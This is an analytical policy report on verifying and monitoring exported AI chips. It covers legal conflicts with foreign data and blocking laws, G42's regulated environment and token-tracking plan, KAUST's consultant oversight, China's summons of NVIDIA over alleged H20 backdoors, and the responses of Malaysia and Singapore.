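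The penalties are also lopsided. A serious breach of Article 36 can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost:

8,192 × $30,000 ≈ $246 million

The fine alone would not deter an operator that badly needed the chips. The Chinese authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its permits, and those threats are more likely to deter it.

Citing foreign law in a US court offers limited protection against disclosure. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that American courts could still order disclosure despite the French blocking law, although judges should weigh the foreign interest. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to address conflicts with foreign law in advance.

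Governments can settle this kind of conflict by agreement, as they did in a dispute over company audits. American law requires the auditors of companies listed in the United States to open their files to a US oversight board, but for more than a decade China did not give the board full access to auditors there. In 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to remove companies from American stock exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors. The two governments signed an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors examined files in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board reported complete access. The files contained far more information than a location check would, and China's law allowed their disclosure, but only through a deal that included Beijing.

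### Arrangements that avoid the collision

| Arrangement | Personal-data rules | Localisation duties | Blocking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host verifies locally and only the verdict leaves | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | Still apply, unless the host's own agency sends the verdict |
| One aggregate report for a whole site | Avoided, if it names nobody | Usually avoided | Still apply |
| Reports go to the chip maker only | Apply if there is personal data | May still apply | Mostly avoided in the EU, doubtful in China |
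| The two governments sign an agreement | Still apply, but the agreement can supply the legal grounds | The host can grant an exception | Can be satisfied |

After local verification in Frankfurt, an aggregate report could show that all 8,192 chips passed on 1 December, without identifiers or utilisation records. This would suit the Data Act's requirement to disclose as little as possible. The host state's export authority could deliver the report, so the operator would not be answering a foreign agency. This arrangement resembles the EDPB's advice that companies should generally refer foreign requests to the national authority where governments have agreed to cooperate in that field.

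Only an agreement between governments deals directly with the blocking rules. Article 48 and Article 32 recognise international agreements, and Chinese authorities could give their approval as part of one. The Saudi privacy law lists obligations under such agreements among its grounds for transferring data. Companies can also bring governments into a private deal, as Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 did with their assurance agreement.

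Tax authorities have a similar problem because they automatically exchange personal data with other countries, and the GDPR's exceptions mainly suit occasional transfers. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would clarify that one exception can cover periodic or automated exchanges under international tax agreements, provided that member states ensure appropriate safeguards. This clarification would not cover export controls. A chip agreement could copy the approach, but it would have to either authorise private operators to report directly to BIS or send the reports through a government office. If the reports contained no personal data, negotiators could leave out the GDPR and concentrate on who receives the verdict and what BIS may do with it.

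## What the Gulf states agreed to

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted large numbers of American AI chips, and the US government would not release them without assurances about who would use them. Both countries accepted monitoring in return for the chips. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, has offered to show American officials far more than the location of its chips. How likely other countries are to follow depends on why the Gulf states agreed and how much of its offer G42 has implemented.

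### Huawei out, Microsoft in

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, builds data centres and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

G42's first concessions concerned China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers for its data centres (Fortune, 2023). G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, although a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw reportedly took them over.

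Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and received a seat on its board. The two companies backed the deal with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology. At this stage, G42 was therefore opening its records mainly to Microsoft rather than to a US agency.

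The first known export licence under the partnership followed in September 2024, for a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* describes its terms, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and anyone on the Entity List. It also had to exclude anyone who was physically in China or worked for an organisation headquartered there. The licence banned using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

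A location check could not enforce any of these terms. Microsoft would have to know the nationality, employer and whereabouts of everyone with access.

### Large promises and slow licences

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership. It included plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus and allowed for up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips a year. Saudi Arabia announced its own deals that month. Humain, its state-backed AI company, spoke of 600,000 chips over three years.

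The chips were slow to arrive. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company's safeguards already exceeded licence conditions (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). Semafor pointed out that this left G42 with few security upgrades to offer.

On 19 November the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows "both companies" to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a top Blackwell product, which leaves it slightly unclear whether the limit applies to each company or to the two combined. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) both report that the limit was 35,000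 each, so the total was 70,000. G42's share was about a third of the 100,000 a year it had sought.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce did not list these in its statement and said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The two companies had therefore accepted a duty to report before the exact requirements were public, and perhaps before the companies themselves knew them.

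Humain received at least some Blackwell chips that December, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had reached his country, but did not say how many.

### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of controls on the data centre and the people who use it. Most of these controls do not involve features of the chip. G42 lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others.

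Semafor reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centres. It also keeps the computing systems physically separate from security cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker cannot use a flaw in a camera to reach the servers. Telemetry lets G42 notice changes in computing activity that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to worry national security officials.

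Semafor traces G42's work on secure systems to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which the UAE and other countries saw as a threat to their control over their own data. G42 now uses the RTE's safeguards, which came out of that work, to reassure the US government.

With the RTE alone, BIS must rely on what G42 reports or an auditor finds. G42's next proposal would give American officials a more direct view.

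### Tracking every token

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that gives several parties the same up-to-date information. The system would provide continuous, verifiable information about the location, control and authorised use of the American chips in G42's data centres. G42 also said it would use cryptography to track computing activity down to individual tokens.

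That would be a very large number of records. If 35,000 chips each processed 1,000 tokens a second, the daily total would be:

35,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 trillion tokens

G42 has not explained how the tracking would work, but it would presumably record totals for each job. One possible system would have four steps:

1. G42 checks a customer and issues it a digital credential.
2. Each job carries the credential, and the cluster counts the tokens it processes for that customer.
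3. The chips separately produce a signed count of all the tokens they have processed.
4. The recipient compares the two counts. If the chips processed 3 trillion tokens in a day but approved customers account for only 2.97 trillion, someone without approval may have used the other 30 billion.

The recipient would learn only whether the two counts matched in a private version of this system, but would see each customer's name, jobs and token counts in a more intrusive one. Neither would catch an approved customer secretly reselling its access to a Chinese company unless somebody also investigated what the customer was doing.

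Token counts would reveal more about a training run than telemetry alone. An observer who knew the power and utilisation of the laboratory's 8,192 rented chips could work out only that parameters multiplied by training tokens came to about 1.4 × 10²⁴. If the observer also knew that the run had processed 10 trillion tokens, a single division would give the size of the model:

(1.4 × 10²⁴) ÷ 10¹³ = 140 billion parameters

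The full model could still be larger if it used only some of its parameters on each token, but much of the uncertainty that had protected the laboratory would be gone.

The table compares G42's plan with a timed location check.

| What the recipient could learn | Timed location check | G42's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Yes | Yes, along with who physically controls the chips |
| Which chips there are, and how many | Only for chips that reply | Yes, for the regulated chips in G42's data centres |
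| Software state | No | Not specified |
| Telemetry | No | Yes, at least on use of computing power |
| Customer's identity | No | Probably, since the plan includes checks on end users |
| Content of the work | No | Not promised, but checking for authorised use might require some of it |

It is also unclear who would see the information. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was improperly using G42's clusters (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI security*). The UAE embassy says the information would go to "US partners", which could include companies as well as agencies. In its own, more cautious announcement, G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with the relevant authorities.

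The announcement also omits several details that a customer would want. G42 did not say whether officials would have a live connection or receive reports, how long anyone would keep the data, or whether the recipient would see customers' names. It also did not say what would happen after a suspicious reading, or whether the UAE government would see the same display.

Accounts of progress are inconsistent. In November 2025 G42 said that its chip licence built on a common operating picture developed with the United States, but three months later it announced that it intended to create one. In April 2026 the State Department described the RTE as "already operational" but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The embassy now says that G42 is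 piloting it, although the same page describes the tracking of every token as already under way.

Most likely, the RTE is in use and the common operating picture is still a trial. G42 may have used "common operating picture" in November to mean a shared understanding between governments. The system is weak evidence of acceptance until someone in Washington receives its output.

### The consultant at KAUST

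Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) has gone further with a different approach, in which an American consultancy approved by the Commerce Department oversees compliance with the export licence for the GPU section of its Shaheen III supercomputer. The machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026 and is the fastest in the Middle East.

The main account of this arrangement, *Verifying the Stack* (2026), comes from Alvarez & Marsal, the consultancy involved. The paper discloses the firm's involvement and that its team helped design G42's RTE while working at another firm. It argues for giving outside consultants a permanent role in AI exports, so the firm has a commercial interest in presenting KAUST as a success.

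Alvarez & Marsal describes a system at KAUST that relies heavily on people. Since 2009 a committee at the university has evaluated proposals to use its supercomputers. KAUST adapted this process to include the controls on AI models, checks on end use and rules for handling data that the export licence required. More generally, the consultancy recommends approving individual projects instead of giving users blanket access, keeping inventories of chips by serial number and controlling the export of trained model weights. It also recommends that the consultant monitor compliance continuously and report to the government.

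A consultant's review may be more intrusive for a cloud customer or researcher than an automatic report from the chip, because the consultant has to ask what a project is for to know whether it is allowed. But the consultant could keep much of the detail to itself and give BIS only its conclusions. Alvarez & Marsal doesn't say how much of what it sees at KAUST it passes on.

A private consultant would not satisfy a host that wanted a neutral verifier, because the exporting state approves the firm and can presumably withdraw its approval. The consultancy acknowledges that nobody has settled how to accredit such firms, control their conflicts of interest or decide who is liable for mistakes.

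The evidence that the approach works is weaker than the paper suggests. KAUST's ranking shows only that the university could run a fast machine under oversight, not that the oversight prevented misuse. Alvarez & Marsal gives no figures for rejected projects, suspicious users or breaches.

Its examples from G42 are weaker still, because neither shows much about how well American monitoring works in Abu Dhabi. It credits the company's controlled environment with producing the medical model Med42, but Med42 was public in October 2023, almost a year before the first reported export licence. It also cites Jais 2, an Arabic language model, but Axios reported in 2024 that G42 was training an earlier Jais model in the United States.

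The claim that the RTE exists has better independent support, because the State Department called it operational. Alvarez & Marsal also says that BIS has cited G42's framework as a model for future licences, which would matter if BIS required the same of countries with less money and less influence in Washington. The consultancy estimates that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation, and that getting there would account for a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost.

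### The upgrade of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured export-control group, which includes many longstanding American allies. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, no longer need licences for advanced AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American companies operating in the UAE received the same treatment. Other companies in the country still need a licence.

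The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its progress in controlling sensitive exports as the reasons for the favorable treatment. It does not mention the RTE or the common operating picture, and does not require G42 to finish building the latter.

The exemption for American companies has no end date, but G42's and Core42's authorisations expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their approved status. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

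Even after G42 had removed Huawei's equipment and offered to let Washington monitor its clusters, the simplest way for it to keep its access was to become American-owned. The July rule and the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November both favour American ownership over verification, though a good compliance record might still help G42 in an application.

Just Security argues that the upgrade also weakened American oversight. Earlier licences had limited Chinese customers' remote access to data centres in the UAE, and those limits lapsed when the licences were no longer required. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagreed, saying the new status would strengthen AI security and calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

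Just Security was probably right about the licence conditions in July, though the rule left other restrictions on end users in place. The November remote-access rule has since closed part of the gap.

The exemption for government agencies may also have made G42's offer easier for the UAE to accept. Helberg described a system for clusters that G42 owns and uses. A ministry that wanted to keep its work private could now buy chips directly and run them outside that system. There is no public evidence that any ministry has done this, but doing so would let the state be open about its commercial data centres without revealing its most sensitive computing.

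### Why they agreed

The obvious explanation for the Gulf states' agreement is their dependence on American chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the Biden administration as assuming that foreign governments would "jump through procedural hoops" for superior American technology. G42's behaviour fits this assumption, since the alternatives to NVIDIA that it pursued (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm) are also American. Huawei offers AI services in both Gulf countries, but by returning to Huawei, G42 would have reversed the concession that opened the way to the Microsoft deal.

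Many countries depend on American chips, but few have offered to track every token. The UAE also depends on the United States for its security. Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the July upgrade was a reward for military help. The UAE also already hosts American officials. Customs officers inspect travellers and enforce American law at a facility in Abu Dhabi, and BIS has an export control officer in the country.

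The war also weakened the argument that disclosing where chips are held would help an enemy target them. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran threatened the large campus that G42 is building. Iran presumably didn't need an American register of chips to find these sites. A government facing such attacks may value closer ties with Washington more than keeping the location of its largest data centres secret.

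State control made the decision easier. In Malaysia, a private operator might accept NVIDIA's terms while its government objected. In the UAE, the official responsible for national security also chairs G42, the company that would send the reports. He could weigh the commercial gain against the security risk himself, and G42's agreement left little doubt that the state had consented. Humain is also close to its government, but KAUST is a university and had a research community to consider.

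Neither country allows political parties, so neither had an opposition politician like Sitaram Yechury, who attacked India's inspection terms. That makes the lack of public objection hard to interpret. Some Emirati officials or business owners may dislike the arrangement and have no safe way to say so.

Disclosure was one part of a much larger bargain. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing it to fulfil its investment promises. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) welcomed the November approvals and pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip manufacturing.

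A more controversial investment came shortly before Trump returned to office, when a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump's family. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee wrote that the investment and later decisions favouring the UAE raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying Washington wanted to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has formally found improper conduct.

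These explanations overlap too much to isolate the effect of disclosure, but Saudi Arabia offers a rough comparison. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42, under the same stated conditions, although G42's security framework was much better known. This suggests that G42's more elaborate safeguards brought it little extra benefit at that point. In July 2026 only the UAE received the upgrade, but it had also given military help that BIS specifically praised. Disclosure may have been necessary to make the sales politically defensible, but the record gives little reason to think it was enough.

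Alvarez & Marsal wants other operators to copy the two projects but accepts that they were unusual. Both had support from heads of state, years to plan and individually negotiated licences. A private operator in a country without a defence partnership would have few of these advantages.

### Whether G42 volunteered

Helberg repeatedly called G42's common operating picture voluntary. This was true in the narrow sense that no published rule required a company to track tokens. Commerce had also approved G42's purchases three months before the announcement.

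But G42 was bargaining from a weak position, even though it announced the offer itself, and it designed its monitoring around what the US government wanted. When Commerce approved the sales, BIS was still settling the reporting requirements. G42 had few of its chips, if any, and would need further approvals to fill the campus. It was also trying to overcome years of suspicion. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that a former CIA operative who had investigated G42's Chinese links later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands.

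The 2024 licence was closer to compulsion, because Microsoft had to run the data centre on the American terms or do without the chips. KAUST's case looks similar because its licence required the controls, although the university had some freedom in how it met them.

A better test of G42's willingness began in July 2026, when its licence requirement was suspended. G42 welcomed the change and promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards", but did not mention the common operating picture. The embassy still says that the pilot is under way. G42 has a strong reason to continue the pilot until April 2027, because it may then need BIS's approval again. It would be fair to call the system voluntary if G42 completed it after securing permanent access.

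### The customers of the data centres

G42's planned campus would provide computing power to the UAE and the wider region, and part of it is for OpenAI. Neither G42's announcement nor the published parts of Helberg's testimony mention any consultation with foreign customers about the monitoring.

OpenAI is in a better position than most cloud customers. It is an American company with access to officials in Washington, and the July rule approves it by name to receive chips in the UAE. A bank in Jordan that rented a few dozen GPUs would have much less influence. It might have to prove its identity to G42, which might then share the bank's name and token counts with American officials under an agreement that Jordan had no part in negotiating.

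The bank could refuse and rent from someone else. To decide, it would need to know what G42 collects and who receives it, which G42 has not fully explained. Data laws in the bank's country might also restrict what it could send to such a data centre.

Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges this problem. It says that large-scale checks on how customers use chips require either inspecting inputs and outputs, which conflicts with customer confidentiality and data-sovereignty rules, or telemetry that can identify the use without reading the content. It considers such telemetry only partly developed. Until it improves, an operator that promises Washington complete transparency will have difficulty also promising its customers privacy.

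## How China, Europe and Asian hosts have responded

The Gulf states wanted American protection as well as American chips, so their agreement is weak evidence of how governments in other positions would respond. China publicly objected to chip tracking before any law required it, and it has its own chips as an alternative. Malaysia and Singapore depend on American hardware much as the Gulf states do, but both have complained that the US government tells them too little.

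### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

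The regulator's evidence came from the United States. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it cited lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, added Representative Foster's claim that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. The regulator did not describe any test of an H20. NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors.

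These statements justified asking questions, but they were weak evidence that anyone could switch off an H20. Foster was talking about locating chips, and the Chip Security Act was only a proposal. Beijing was mostly objecting to what American law might require of later chips.

A summons is not itself a penalty, and the highest fine that Geopolitechs thought likely was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Asia Times relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA had just ordered 300,000 H20s worth about $3.6 billion, or $12,000 each, so the fine would have equaled the price of about six chips. A formal cybersecurity review was a much bigger threat. In 2023 the CAC took less than two months to fail the American memory-chip maker Micron. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

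### Security, bargaining or protection

The timing of the summons fits several motives. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that collect data and send it back. Soon afterwards the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed exploring location verification. American and Chinese officials held trade talks on 28 and 29 July.

According to Asia Times, the United States had agreed in June to let H20 shipments resume as part of an exchange that included Chinese rare earths. China's commerce ministry denied asking for the chip. Beijing could treat the H20's return as a smaller concession by casting doubt on the chip.

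Chinese chip makers also stood to gain. One columnist quoted by Asia Times claimed that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese companies bought the H20 only for its higher bandwidth and NVIDIA's software. Another commentator said that companies using Chinese chips would win in the end.

China's later purchases help to distinguish between these motives. In January 2026 Washington began considering licences for the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 and is about six times as powerful. If the H20 had a hidden tracking or shutdown function, the H200 would probably have it too. Washington also required the chips to pass through an American testing laboratory so that it could charge a 25% tariff, which gave Americans physical access to them before delivery. Beijing reportedly still approved purchases by three Chinese firms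 that month.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from an American think tank, cites reports that Beijing was approving chip imports selectively. According to these reports, it required minimum purchases of Chinese chips in some cases, under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. A purchase ratio guarantees sales for Chinese chipmakers but does not protect the machines that contain foreign chips.

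Few H200s reached China at first, although Washington had approved far more sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS issued for NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

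Beijing then relaxed a little because its AI companies were short of computing power for training. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief from a bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the aim. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

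If Beijing set that last condition, fear of American observation does not explain it well, because NVIDIA and BIS can observe a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai. The condition would do more to reserve the mainland market for Chinese chip makers, although it would also keep foreign chips out of sensitive Chinese networks.

China's security concern was probably genuine for government bodies and critical infrastructure, since it is consistent with the Micron decision and China's long resistance to American inspectors. For private companies, the wish to protect domestic chip makers explains more of what Beijing did. Beijing still allowed some H200 imports when companies needed them.

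China's chip purchases after mid-November are weaker evidence of Beijing's views, because Nvidia had also pulled back from sales to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of this on 18 November.

Tang and Tran warn that extra monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own hardware, which shortens the period in which American companies have influence there. This is plausible, but they also found that access to the H200 did not seem to change China's push for self-reliance, so monitoring can at most have sped up a policy Beijing was already following.

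### Europe's complaint is mainly about supply

NVIDIA's November 2026 requirement to use Fleet Intelligence applies to both European and Asian neoclouds. But the US government has asked less of Europe, since none of the five countries in the new licence rule is an EU member.

After the model cut-off of June 2026, European officials complained mainly about access to American technology. A chip that reported its region and kept working would not change those complaints, and neither would a chip that reported nothing if Washington could still stop the next shipment. Europe's talk of technological sovereignty is therefore weak evidence that its governments would reject a location check.

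The European Commission has proposed restrictions on buying from high-risk suppliers, which could in principle apply to an American chip that reports to an American company. But excluding NVIDIA would leave European operators without comparable chips.

Public contracts may matter sooner. The Data Act already requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data against unlawful access by foreign governments. A German ministry renting 500 GPUs, for example, might ask each bidder how it would keep utilisation records from BIS. A neocloud enrolled in Fleet Intelligence would have to explain that NVIDIA, which is subject to American orders, holds up to a year of them. If the ministry insisted that no telemetry leave the building, the neocloud might have to choose between the contract and NVIDIA's terms. A large American cloud company would not face the Fleet Intelligence requirement, but American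 orders would be a problem for it too.

### Malaysia asks for names

Malaysia has had to build its controls quickly. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025, after American pressure, it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. Its customs officers seized chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) and *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The headlines give the values in Singapore dollars. Together the seizures were worth about 25 million US dollars, the price of about 850 H100s.

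Remote customers are a much larger matter. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the server and cooling, that half could power:

700,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip = 500,000 chips

The true number is lower, because many of those buildings run ordinary servers. Still, the customs permit covers none of this business, and Malaysian rules do not require data centres to name their end users. NVIDIA goes further than Malaysian law by requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

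The weakness of Malaysia's records became clear in November 2026, when American suspicions about Megaspeed, the cloud company that rented capacity to Chinese firms, became a public scandal. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because nobody had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country.

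A timed location check could have answered much of that question. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 km from Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A chip that answered a server in Singapore within 19 milliseconds would be no more than 1,900 km away, and therefore outside China. A chip still in Johor should easily reply in time, even if it added a delay to hide its exact position. Inspectors could have started with the chips that didn't reply, though a missing reply would not have proved diversion.

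Malaysia's government mostly agreed to comply with Washington's new rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari said operators buying American GPUs must follow American regulations and that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially set out its requirements. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, Malaysia ordered the 117 projects not to do business with them.

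On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". His complaint supports the worry that a host state may know less about its own data centres than the exporter does. But Malaysia could collect much of this information itself by licensing imports or questioning the companies behind the 117 projects it has approved.

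The News International adds that the list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. If so, competitors could see who held the chips, and some operators might dislike that more than a confidential report to BIS.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His position concerns factories and trade, and is not consent to monitoring in data centres. Explaining why he was willing to bargain, Anwar said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

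### Singapore offers to host the checks

Singapore distinguishes more sharply between enforcing American law and letting Americans enforce it. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying "We do not enforce America's export controls". He then described talks on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". A week earlier, the day after Washington announced its licence rule, he had offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore used their chips.

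Singapore had already facilitated such a check once. BIS checked goods, documents and end use on site at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Access to the site evidently did not settle the matter by itself, because BIS took another 17 months to blacklist the company.

Singapore's own investigation began in February 2025 and struggled to get information from abroad. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the American server maker Supermicro gave investigators very little help. Singapore also asked the US government for information while offering it access, and Wong said that not all of the information was forthcoming. The minister Josephine Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information.

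Cooperation with Malaysia also seemed limited. On 13 November the Malaysian trade ministry said it was working closely with Singapore and the United States. Anwar said the same day that neither country had made a formal request about the case, but that Malaysia would collaborate.

Singapore has a commercial reason for its openness. Tham reports that it accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's reported revenue, but that only 1% of the company's chips were in use there in 2025. Most of the sales recorded in Singapore involve chips that never enter the country. A scheme that checked where chips were could therefore help Singapore show that it had not received most of them. Wong said his government was more concerned about the small share that companies and data centres in Singapore use.

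The US government welcomed the offer. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who had also praised G42, wanted Singapore to shape the standard for such centres and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep access to American technology. He did not publicly commit to lifting the licence requirement.

### The cases side by side

India's 2009 agreement on defence equipment is relevant because India had alternatives, with French, Swedish and Russian fighter jets competing for the same contract. It carries less weight than the chip cases because it concerns weapons.

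| State | What was asked, and by whom | Were rivals available? | What was offered | What the state said | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | US lawmakers proposed location checks; later licences required customer screening | Yes, Chinese chips with weaker software | H20s, then H200s | Chips might allow tracking and shutdown | Summoned NVIDIA and rationed imports |
| EU | NVIDIA requires neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence | Not comparable ones | Continued supply | Wants reliable access | Sought guarantees and proposed limits on high-risk suppliers |
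| Malaysia | The US wanted tighter export control and customer checks; NVIDIA requires Fleet Intelligence | Chinese chips, well behind | Continued access and investment | Will comply, but needs importers' names | Required export permits and made seizures |
| Singapore | The US inspected Megaspeed and now requires licences; NVIDIA requires Fleet Intelligence | Chinese chips, well behind | "Trusted access" | Will host checks but not enforce US law | Allowed an inspection and investigated companies |
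| India, 2009 | The US wanted to verify defence equipment | Yes, for fighter jets | Advanced weapons | Consultation protects sovereignty | Agreed to checks at a set date and place |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | The US required security and reporting | Chinese chips, well behind | Up to 35,000 GB300s for each company | Welcomed the approvals | Their companies accepted reporting, and G42 offered more |

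The Asian and Gulf states without good substitutes mostly complied, then bargained over who would do the checking and what they would get in return. Malaysia wanted to enforce the rules itself using American information, while Singapore preferred that American officials enforce them with Singaporean help. China, which had substitutes, restricted its purchases. India also had substitutes but accepted verification on negotiated terms, so having substitutes may get a state a better bargain without leading it to refuse verification.

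This pattern is only suggestive. China is the main target of the American controls, so it would have reasons to distrust American chips even if Huawei made none. Those controls have also encouraged China to develop its own chips, so the effect of rivalry is hard to separate from the effect of having alternatives. The table doesn't include an American ally with competitive AI chips of its own, which would be the most informative case.

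The hosts had different incentives to cooperate. The Gulf deals involved defence and investment, while Malaysia was trying to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit. Some of the most important terms are secret or unsettled, including the Gulf companies' reporting duties and Singapore's enforcement mechanism. Malaysia and Singapore made most of their statements within three weeks of the November rule, when both wanted Washington to keep approving chip exports. They may become less accommodating if it does not grant the licences.

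The requests differ too much to compare strictly. Malaysia's permits concern shipments, Singapore's inspection concerned one company, and G42's offer covers in detail how its chips are used. None of these governments publicly faced a choice between a revealing report and a private one for the same chips.

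## What arms-control inspections show about limited access

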